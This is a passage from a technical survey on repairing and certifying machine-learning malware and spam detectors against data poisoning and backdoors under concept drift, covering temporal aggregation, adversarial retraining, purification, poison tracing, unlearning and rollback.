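Repeated retraining creates a further problem for DPA, because its certificate applies to the total number of poisoned samples in the training set. If an attacker gets five samples a month past the filter and the detector keeps all its data, a certificate for 14 poisoned samples no longer holds in the third month, when the total reaches 15.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attacker's time instead of the number of samples. They give each sample a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. The attacker may add and remove any number of samples but can't backdate them. Two measures describe the attack:

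earliness = last collection period − first poisoned period + 1

duration = last poisoned period − first poisoned period + 1

If an operator collects data until the end of December and the attacker was active from June through August, the earliness is seven months and the duration is three months.

The date on which the operator first received a file is safer to use than the timestamp inside it, which malware authors can forge. Yang, Wang and colleagues altered timestamps to create some of their poisoned copies. Wang and Feizi suggest using the date of receipt when data is collected continuously.

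Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains only one new model per period, using the latest n periods of data. The operator keeps the earlier models, and the newest k models vote on each file under inspection. The micromodels of Cretu and colleagues voted in a similar way, but on which training samples to keep.

Suppose 24 monthly models, each trained on one month of data, all call a file malicious. If the poison first appeared τ months ago, it can have affected only the newest τ models. The other 24 − τ votes are safe, and the verdict stands if

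24 − τ ≥ τ + t

where t again depends on the tie rule. The verdict is therefore safe from any poison that began within the last 12 months, or 11 if ties count as benign. It makes no difference whether the attacker uploaded ten files or a million.

Training each model on more months of data lets an attack of the same length affect more models. If each model trains on n months, a poisoned month enters n models, and an attack lasting τ months can affect τ + n − 1 of them. The unanimous vote can withstand at most 12 affected models, and 12 only if ties are broken correctly. It can therefore withstand a 12-month attack when n = 1, but only a one-month attack when n = 12.

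### A test on monthly news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on the task of sorting 191,939 HuffPost headlines, published between February 2012 and December 2017, into 41 news categories. They classified the headlines from each of the last 35 months with models trained only on earlier months. Few other evaluations of poisoning defences follow a system through regular updates.

With 24 models and one month of data per model, the method lost little accuracy. For a sizeable share of the headlines, it guaranteed the correct category against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Each guarantee applies to a single headline, so it covers targeted poisoning. Wang and Feizi calculated the guarantees from the votes of models trained on clean data, without carrying out any attacks.

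They also measured how much a single model depended on recent data.

| Category | Accuracy, latest month | Accuracy, latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.1% | 53.2% |
| World news | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |

The overall figures barely differ, although older data more than halved accuracy on world news but helped with travel and college. Similarly, older data could make a malware detector worse at recognising families that change every month, but better at recognising rare kinds of legitimate software that change slowly.

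### Long campaigns and new families

An attacker who uploads a few files every month for 13 months can reach 13 of the 24 models, and the guarantee then no longer holds. If each model trains on a single month, the vote is still certified against up to 12 poisoned samples, as in DPA, but a steady campaign would soon exceed that too. The duration also runs from the first poisoned sample to the last, whoever supplied them. The four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter that Google saw in the winter of 2017–18 might have fallen within the limit. But if different spammers try every few months, as Google's account suggests, their attempts could count as one continuous attack that exceeds it.

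*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) has a similar condition. In its analysis, a defence that checks each new task against earlier ones still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total. For example, the condition would hold if an attacker poisoned about 10 of the first 100 updates and 100 of the first 10,000. It would fail if the attacker kept poisoning one update in ten. Convergence describes the model's long-run behaviour, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on the particular file an attacker targets.

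The need for recent data is a more serious obstacle for malware detection. Suppose a new family appears and all the older models miss it. The newest model may recognise it within a month, but the vote won't flag it until 12 or 13 of the 24 models do, about a year later. This delay follows from the guarantee, since samples less than a year old can't overturn a unanimous vote, whether they are poisoned or genuine. Using six models cuts the delay to three or four months, but it also cuts the protection to at most three months.

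Voting caused only a small loss of accuracy on headlines, but the loss may be larger on malware. The Android classifier that Chen, Ding and Wagner left unchanged became much less accurate within six months, and most of the models in a 24-month vote would be older than that. They would still catch some new families, because many resemble older ones. With 200 labelled apps a month, each monthly model would also have only 200 apps to learn from. Training each model on 12 months of data would raise that to 2,400 but give up nearly all the protection against brief attacks.

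Both kinds of certificate allow for added and removed samples only up to a fixed number or within a fixed period, but an attack can also change the training data indirectly, beyond those limits. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that Wang and Feizi's attacker places all the poison at once, while a dynamic attacker can watch how the model responds to each update and adapt. Adapting alone doesn't break the guarantee, because the proof covers any poison within the time limit. Active learning could undermine the guarantee for attacks of limited duration. If poison added in March changes the model that selects samples for labelling in April, analysts may label different genuine files, and April's model may change even though the attacker has stopped. Pseudo-labels create the same problem, because a poisoned model can mislabel the next month's files. The guarantee based on earliness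 would still hold, because it already treats every model since the start of the attack as affected.

### Adversarial retraining under drift

Another approach is adversarial training, in which the operator adds deliberately altered malware to the training data with the correct label. It is mainly a defence against evasion. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tests it on AdvDA, a detector built to adapt to drift with few new labels. One part of AdvDA's neural network learns to tell old samples from new ones, while the rest learns to describe files so that the two are hard to tell apart. This should let the classifier apply what it learned from the many older labels to newer malware.

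The researchers updated AdvDA with 500 labelled files from one month of 2024 and tested it on the next month, and they did this five times. AdvDA converts each program into an image. The first of two attacks, PGD, uses full knowledge of the model to make small changes to every pixel. The second, MalGuise, uses only the detector's scores to decide how to rewrite parts of a real program without changing what it does. The table gives averages over the five updates and over three false alarm rates between 0.5% and 2%.

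| Training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD changes to old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise changes to new malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise changes to old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Protection against one attack did not transfer to the other, and it didn't reliably extend to stronger versions of the same attack. When the pixel changes were four times as large as those in training, PGD succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training on the larger changes reduced that rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

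Drift complicated the choice of training data. Against PGD, the researchers had to alter both old and new files, because the attack still succeeded 28.6% of the time when they altered only the new ones. Against MalGuise, altering the old malware too added little protection and more than halved the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught. The attack results leave out the hardest cases, since the researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught in its original form.

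*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) finds a related problem in classifiers of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Classifiers that were never updated became less accurate on altered apps as the gap between training and test years grew. Retraining on all the data to date reduced this decline but did not eliminate it. The paper suggests that older samples make the model more stable but dilute what it learns about recent apps. The attacks changed lists of app features, and the researchers did not check that the corresponding apps would still run.

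Neither study involved poisoning. Both altered files after training, so the results show how drift complicates robust training, but not whether robust training stops poison. AdvDA's design might even help an attacker. Its training set has roughly 9,000 old files and 500 new ones, and the new files together have half the weight of the old ones. Each new file, including any poisoned one, therefore counts about nine times as much as an old one.

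### Checking files at prediction time

If a backdoor has already entered the model, the operator can still try to recognise files that use it. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, designed a check that also has to cope with drift. It replaces some of a file's most important features with values from randomly chosen training samples and runs the altered versions through the model. If the file passed only because of a trigger, damaging the trigger should change the model's output sharply. For M replaced features, the check calculates

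change(M) = |s(M) − s(0)| / |s(0)| × 100%

where s(M) is the average malware score of the altered versions and s(0) is the score of the original. Yudin and colleagues expected files with a trigger to change the most, unfamiliar but genuine files to change less, and familiar files to change the least.

They first tested the check on botnet and ordinary network traffic. The clean-label backdoors let through 77% to 86% of malicious traffic containing the trigger. To imitate drift, they left one application out of the training data. In one example, with Gmail left out and 100 features replaced, the score changed by about 225% for traffic with the trigger, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The best thresholds across the eight poisoned models were between 140% and 160%. The average change for Gmail falls within that range, so a threshold there could reject much of the traffic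 from a new, legitimate application.

The check still did better than two alternatives. DUBIOUS, an earlier detector of poisoned inputs that also uses noise, made errors on 32% of the familiar and poisoned traffic and on 72% when Gmail was the unfamiliar application. On Android apps, CADE's distances did not separate files with triggers from drifting ones. The noise check again ranked the groups as expected, with the largest changes for apps with a trigger and the next largest for malware from families absent from the training data. Yudin and colleagues report this only as a trend, without a detection rate, and call their results preliminary.

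Each model in the experiments already contained the backdoor, and the drifting samples came from applications or families that the researchers had held back. Despite the paper's title, the experiments did not follow a model through a series of updates. The check leaves the backdoor in place, whereas purification methods such as *PBP* (2024) try to remove it from a trained malware classifier.

The check depends on a trigger that noise can damage. The 60-target attack by Yang, Wang and colleagues has no trigger, because the model classifies the malware as benign based on its ordinary features. Replacing enough of those features might still change the classification, but the same is true of many clean files near the boundary between benign and malicious. Yudin and colleagues tested only backdoors, so their results are not evidence that the check would pick out such a target.

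## How can a poisoned detector be repaired?

An operator who finds that a detector was trained on poisoned data can keep retraining it as usual, fine-tune it on clean data, remove the poisoned samples or return to an earlier version. Regular retraining can restore overall performance within months, but the detector may still miss the file the attacker targeted. Removing the poisoned samples is the most precise repair, but it can begin only after someone notices a file the detector misclassified.

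### Recovery through regular retraining

In *RPAL*, McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2023) tested whether active learning gradually undoes the damage from poisoning. They compared each poisoned Android detector with a hypothetical one that had never been poisoned. The poisoned detector counts as recovered when its F1 score comes within a set tolerance margin of the unpoisoned detector's score. The intercept is the first month in which this happens, and the recovery rate is the share of months from then on in which the score is within the margin.

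Suppose the unpoisoned detector scores 0.80 and the margin is 0.02. The poisoned detector recovers in the first month that it scores at least 0.78. If that is month 7 of 24, and the detector scores at least 0.78 in 14 of the 18 months from month 7 to month 24, the recovery rate is 78%.

The researchers trained on apps from 2014 and tested the detectors over the next 24 months. They reversed the labels of 2% to 16% of the training data. For the updates, the algorithm selected the most uncertain 2% to 16% of the new apps for labelling. The table shows the month of recovery for a margin of 0.02.

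| Features | New apps labelled | 2% poison | 4% poison | 8% poison | 16% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2% | 9 | 16 | 21 | Over 24 |
| Drebin | 16% | 4 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| MaMaDroid | 2% | 9 | 11 | 19 | 21 |
| MaMaDroid | 16% | 3 | 12 | 16 | 21 |

More poison delayed recovery, and extra labelling only partly made up for it. When the poisoning and labelling rates both rose from 2% to 16%, recovery took 19 months instead of 9 with Drebin's features and 21 instead of 9 with MaMaDroid's. Extra labels didn't always help. With 8% poison, the MaMaDroid detector recovered in month 11 when analysts labelled 4% of new apps, but in month 16 when they labelled 16%, possibly because the unpoisoned detector it is compared with also improves with more labels.

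The detector using Drebin's features had the higher F1 score 96.5% of the time, but the one using MaMaDroid's features recovered both sooner and more steadily in eight of the 16 combinations of poisoning and labelling rates. In the other eight, neither recovered both sooner and more steadily.

McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Active Learning on Availability Data Poisoning for Android Malware*, extended the tests to 2018 and compared three classifiers. With a margin of 0.05, recovery took nine months on average and the recovery rate was 70%, compared with 42% with no margin. The choice of classifier affected the recovery rate less than the amounts of poison and labelling did, although a neural network did better than a linear classifier in 24 settings and worse in four.

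### Why a chosen file may still get through

Both studies used availability poisoning, which lowers the F1 score enough that its recovery can show whether a repair worked. Targeted poisoning barely changes the score. With a margin of 0.02, the detectors in the 60-target attack by Yang, Wang and colleagues would count as recovered before their first update, while still misclassifying most of the targets.

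Retraining can correct the verdict on one file only if the new data includes correctly labelled samples that resemble it. Active learning may not supply these samples if it selects files the detector is uncertain about. A detector trained on 100 mislabelled copies of a spying program may be confident that the program is harmless, and active learning would then pass over similar files.

Discarding old data is more dependable. If a detector trains from scratch on the latest three months of data, poison from March is gone by the update at the end of June. But the detector loses its older examples of genuine malware, and the attacker can send more poison. The poison's effect can also outlast the poisoned samples if the operator keeps training the old model instead of starting from scratch, or if the poisoned model assigned pseudo-labels to later files.

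### Purifying the model

*PBP* describes a method for removing a backdoor from a trained neural network using a small set of clean data. The method relies on the network's batch normalisation layers, which record the mean and variance of the values that pass through them during training. Poisoned samples contributed to those records, which therefore contain traces of the backdoor.

The defender first trains a new network on the clean data. Its training minimises

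classification loss + α × Σₗ (‖μₗ − μ̃ₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ − σ̃²ₗ‖)

where μₗ and σ²ₗ are the means and variances at layer l of the suspect network, μ̃ₗ and σ̃²ₗ are those of the new one, and α sets the weight of the comparison. This makes the new network imitate the suspect one, including, it is hoped, its backdoor. The defender notes which neurons have the largest gradients during this training, by default the top 5%, and then discards the new network.

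The defender next adds random noise to the suspect network's weights and fine-tunes it on the same clean data. On every other step, the weights of the marked neurons move in the opposite direction from normal:

new weight = old weight − η × m × gradient

Here η is the step size, and m is −1 for marked neurons and 1 for the rest. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 0.2 and η is 0.1, an ordinary step changes the weight to 0.48 and a reversed step changes it to 0.52. The reversed steps should disrupt the backdoor, while the ordinary steps between them preserve the network's ability to classify clean files.

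The researchers tested this repair on two backdoors, each planted in a single training run. The backdoor in EMBER's Windows programs let any malware carrying the trigger evade detection, while the one in AndroZoo's Android apps worked for only one malware family. The repair used clean data amounting to 10% of the training data.

| Data | Poisoning rate | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
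|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.2% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| EMBER | 5% | 99.4% | 17.6% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| AndroZoo | 0.5% | 82.9% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| AndroZoo | 1% | 99.9% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| AndroZoo | 5% | 99.7% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The EMBER attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time after fine-tuning with any of five other methods. Its trigger got 70% of malware past a network that had never been poisoned, so purification also gave some protection against evasion.

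*PBP* attributes the loss of accuracy to harmless files that the repaired network flags as malware. About 90% of the AndroZoo apps are harmless, so a drop of only 1.8 percentage points means roughly 20,000 extra false alarms per million harmless apps. At the lowest poisoning rate, further training on the clean data recovered much of the loss, raising accuracy from 96.8% to 98.2%, but attack success also rose, from 3.8% to 5.7%.

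Purification still cut attack success on AndroZoo to 4% or less when it used only 1% of the training data, or 983 apps. But accuracy fell to between 91.3% and 95.7%, compared with about 90% for a detector that labelled every app harmless.

The method assumes that the detector has a backdoor and that its trigger changes the behaviour of a limited group of neurons, which the defender can then disrupt. A detector poisoned to pass one unmodified program may do so using the same neurons that recognise ordinary harmless software. The experiments did not include such an attack. They also covered only neural networks, so they don't show how to repair the decision-tree models common in malware detection.

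### When the clean data are old

The data an operator trusts most are often old, because their labels have had time to settle. The clean data in the *PBP* experiments came from the same collections as the training data, so the tests don't show whether older data would work.

The AndroZoo training set contained 323 malware families. Purification with clean samples from only about 30 of them cut attack success to 0.6%, but with samples from three families, attack success stayed at 100%. Clean data that lack the newest families might therefore still be varied enough to remove a backdoor.

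Fine-tuning on last year's files also does nothing to preserve what the network has learned about this year's new malware families. The first step could mark the wrong neurons. If the suspect network's records reflect both a backdoor and several new families, a network trained on old data has to imitate both, and the method has no obvious way to distinguish them. The second step might then damage the neurons that recognise the new families.

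An operator could check for this damage by testing the repaired detector on recent malware. The operator could also add recent files to the clean data if analysts had verified them. But clean-label poison could pass the analysts' verification, and *PBP* leaves the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data to future work.

### Tracing a wrong verdict to its source

If a customer reports spyware that the detector missed, the operator can block that exact file immediately. This doesn't correct the detector, which may still miss slightly altered versions. To repair the detector, the operator has to find the training samples that caused the error.

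Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that starts from the misclassified file and narrows down the training data. It needs the model and all of its training data, and works as follows:

1. For each training sample, calculate how the model's final layer would change if the model had learned nothing from that sample.
2. Divide the samples into two clusters according to these changes.
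3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster, by training it to give every class an equal probability for those samples while still classifying the others correctly.
4. Check the misclassified file again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong verdict as before, treat the forgotten cluster as innocent and set it aside.
5. Divide the remaining samples again, and stop when no further cluster can be set aside.

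The test in step 4 compares the loss on the wrong verdict, which is −ln(p) if the model gives that verdict a probability of p. In one image experiment, the average loss was 0.09 at first, equivalent to a probability of about 91%. It was 0.02 (about 98%) after the model forgot an innocent cluster and 6.91 (about 0.1%) after it forgot the poisoned cluster.

The method tests whole clusters of samples with similar effects on the model, so it can find group poison that RONI misses. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions on one of their image attacks, where precision and recall for finding poisoned samples were both below 69%.

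The researchers tested their tracing method on one malware attack, the clean-label backdoor that Severi, Meyer and colleagues designed for EMBER. It achieved 99.2% precision and 98.2% recall, and each trace took about 58 minutes. Spectral signatures, which the researchers adapted for the same task, achieved only 2.1% precision and 15.1% recall. If the attack used 6,000 poisoned files, the tracing method would miss about 108 of them and wrongly flag about 48 clean files at the measured rates.

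The method also worked against poison aimed at a single unmodified input, with at least 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall, but these tests used only images. With the same recall on a malware detector, it would miss about three of 100 poisoned copies of one target. Those three might do little harm, since the samples it missed in the image tests appeared to contribute little to the attacks.

An attacker who knew the method could not defeat it in the tests. The attacker's most effective countermeasure lowered the method's precision and recall by less than four percentage points with the usual amount of poison. Attempts to disguise the poison also weakened the attack, but Shan and colleagues did not try these disguises on the malware backdoor.

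Each trace lets an operator look for the poison behind one wrong verdict. In the 60-target attack, an operator who noticed one missed program might remove its 100 copies but leave those for the other 59 targets. The operator could use source records to extend the search, for example to everything else the same account uploaded. For models that several parties train together without pooling their data, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to trace a misclassified target to the participants responsible, in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*.

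Source records need careful handling because an attacker may try to cause a misclassification that implicates an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

Most errors in a drifting detector are not caused by poisoning. In tests on five datasets, including EMBER, the method correctly classified evasion attacks and ordinary mistakes as unrelated to poisoning. But the ordinary mistakes came from the datasets' usual test files, so the tests did not cover errors that arise as a detector falls behind new malware over a series of updates.

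### Retraining without the poison, or unlearning it

Once the operator has identified the poison, the simplest repair is to train a new model on the remaining data. An ensemble whose models each train on a separate part of the data takes less work to repair, because the operator only has to replace the models that trained on poison.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen samples without full retraining. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes the ideal result as a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without those samples. This can be simple for a spam filter that counts words. In the earlier SpamBayes example, subtracting the 100 attack emails from the counts returns the spam score of the competitor's name to 0.

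In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) polluted the training data of working systems and then applied unlearning. According to *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025), a review, the systems included a spam filter, a malware detector called Zozzle and a detector of malicious PDF files. Unlearning returned the polluted systems' detection rates to their earlier levels, which shows that it can repair general damage to such detectors. A restored detection rate is weaker evidence that unlearning has repaired the damage for a single target, for the same reason as in the recovery studies. The review also notes that not every learning algorithm can be adapted for unlearning.

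*Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2018) later combined the search for polluted samples with the repair. Its system, KARMA, greatly reduced administrators' manual work in tests on three learning systems.

Neural networks are harder to repair because their weights don't record each sample's contribution separately. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on small photographs, assuming the defender already knows which samples are poison. Two methods kept the network accurate but left it reproducing nearly all the false labels, so an operator who checked only ordinary accuracy would have thought they worked. A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 of unlearning on a malware or spam detector, though one may exist.

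Retraining, like unlearning, works less well when only part of the poison has been found. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that a model retrained on the remaining data can learn the trigger again from the undetected poison. Their method tries to remove the trigger from the existing model using only the known poison. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

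Attackers can also slow down the repair itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison that does this to some unlearning methods, which reduces their main advantage over retraining.

### Rolling back or removing selected samples

An operator who keeps earlier models can go back to one from before the attack. This is quick and doesn't require finding the poisoned samples, but the detector loses everything it has learned since that model was trained.

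| Month | New data | Updated detector |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ordinary files | Flags the attacker's spying program |
| March | 20 files from family A, 10 poisoned files | Recognises A, passes the spying program |
| April | 20 files from family B | Recognises A and B, passes the spying program |
| May | 20 files from family C | Recognises A, B and C, passes the spying program |
| June | A customer reports the spying program | Not yet updated |

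The operator now has three main choices. The last row assumes that tracing finds nine of the ten poisoned files.

| Repair in June | Poisoned files left | New families recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Return to February's model | 0 | None |
| Retrain without March's data | 0 | B and C |
| Retrain without the traced files | 1 | A, B and C |

Rollback stops the attack but exposes users to three families that the detector had already learned to catch. The later the attack is discovered, the greater the loss. Chen and colleagues left one classifier unchanged, and its performance had declined sharply after six months, so an operator who found the poison in September would lose much more by returning to February's model than one who found it earlier.

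The operator could avoid some of this loss by running February's and May's models together until the repair is ready and blocking any file that either one flags. February's model would catch the spying program, and May's would catch the new families. If each model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, together they wrongly flag at most 0.2%.

Old models can also help date the attack. If February's model flags the spying program and March's passes it, the decisive samples probably arrived in March. But an attacker may have begun earlier with too little poison to change the verdict, so February's model isn't necessarily clean. The operator should trace the poison before basing a permanent repair on that model.

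Selective removal takes more work if each model starts from the previous month's. Deleting the poisoned files from storage doesn't remove their effect from the weights that later models inherited. To remove poison added in March, the operator would have to return to February's model, repeat March's update without the poison, and then repeat the updates for April and May. The operator can reuse labels from analysts but has to reassign pseudo-labels that came from the poisoned models. This is possible only if the operator has kept the old models, each month's training data and a record of where every label came from.
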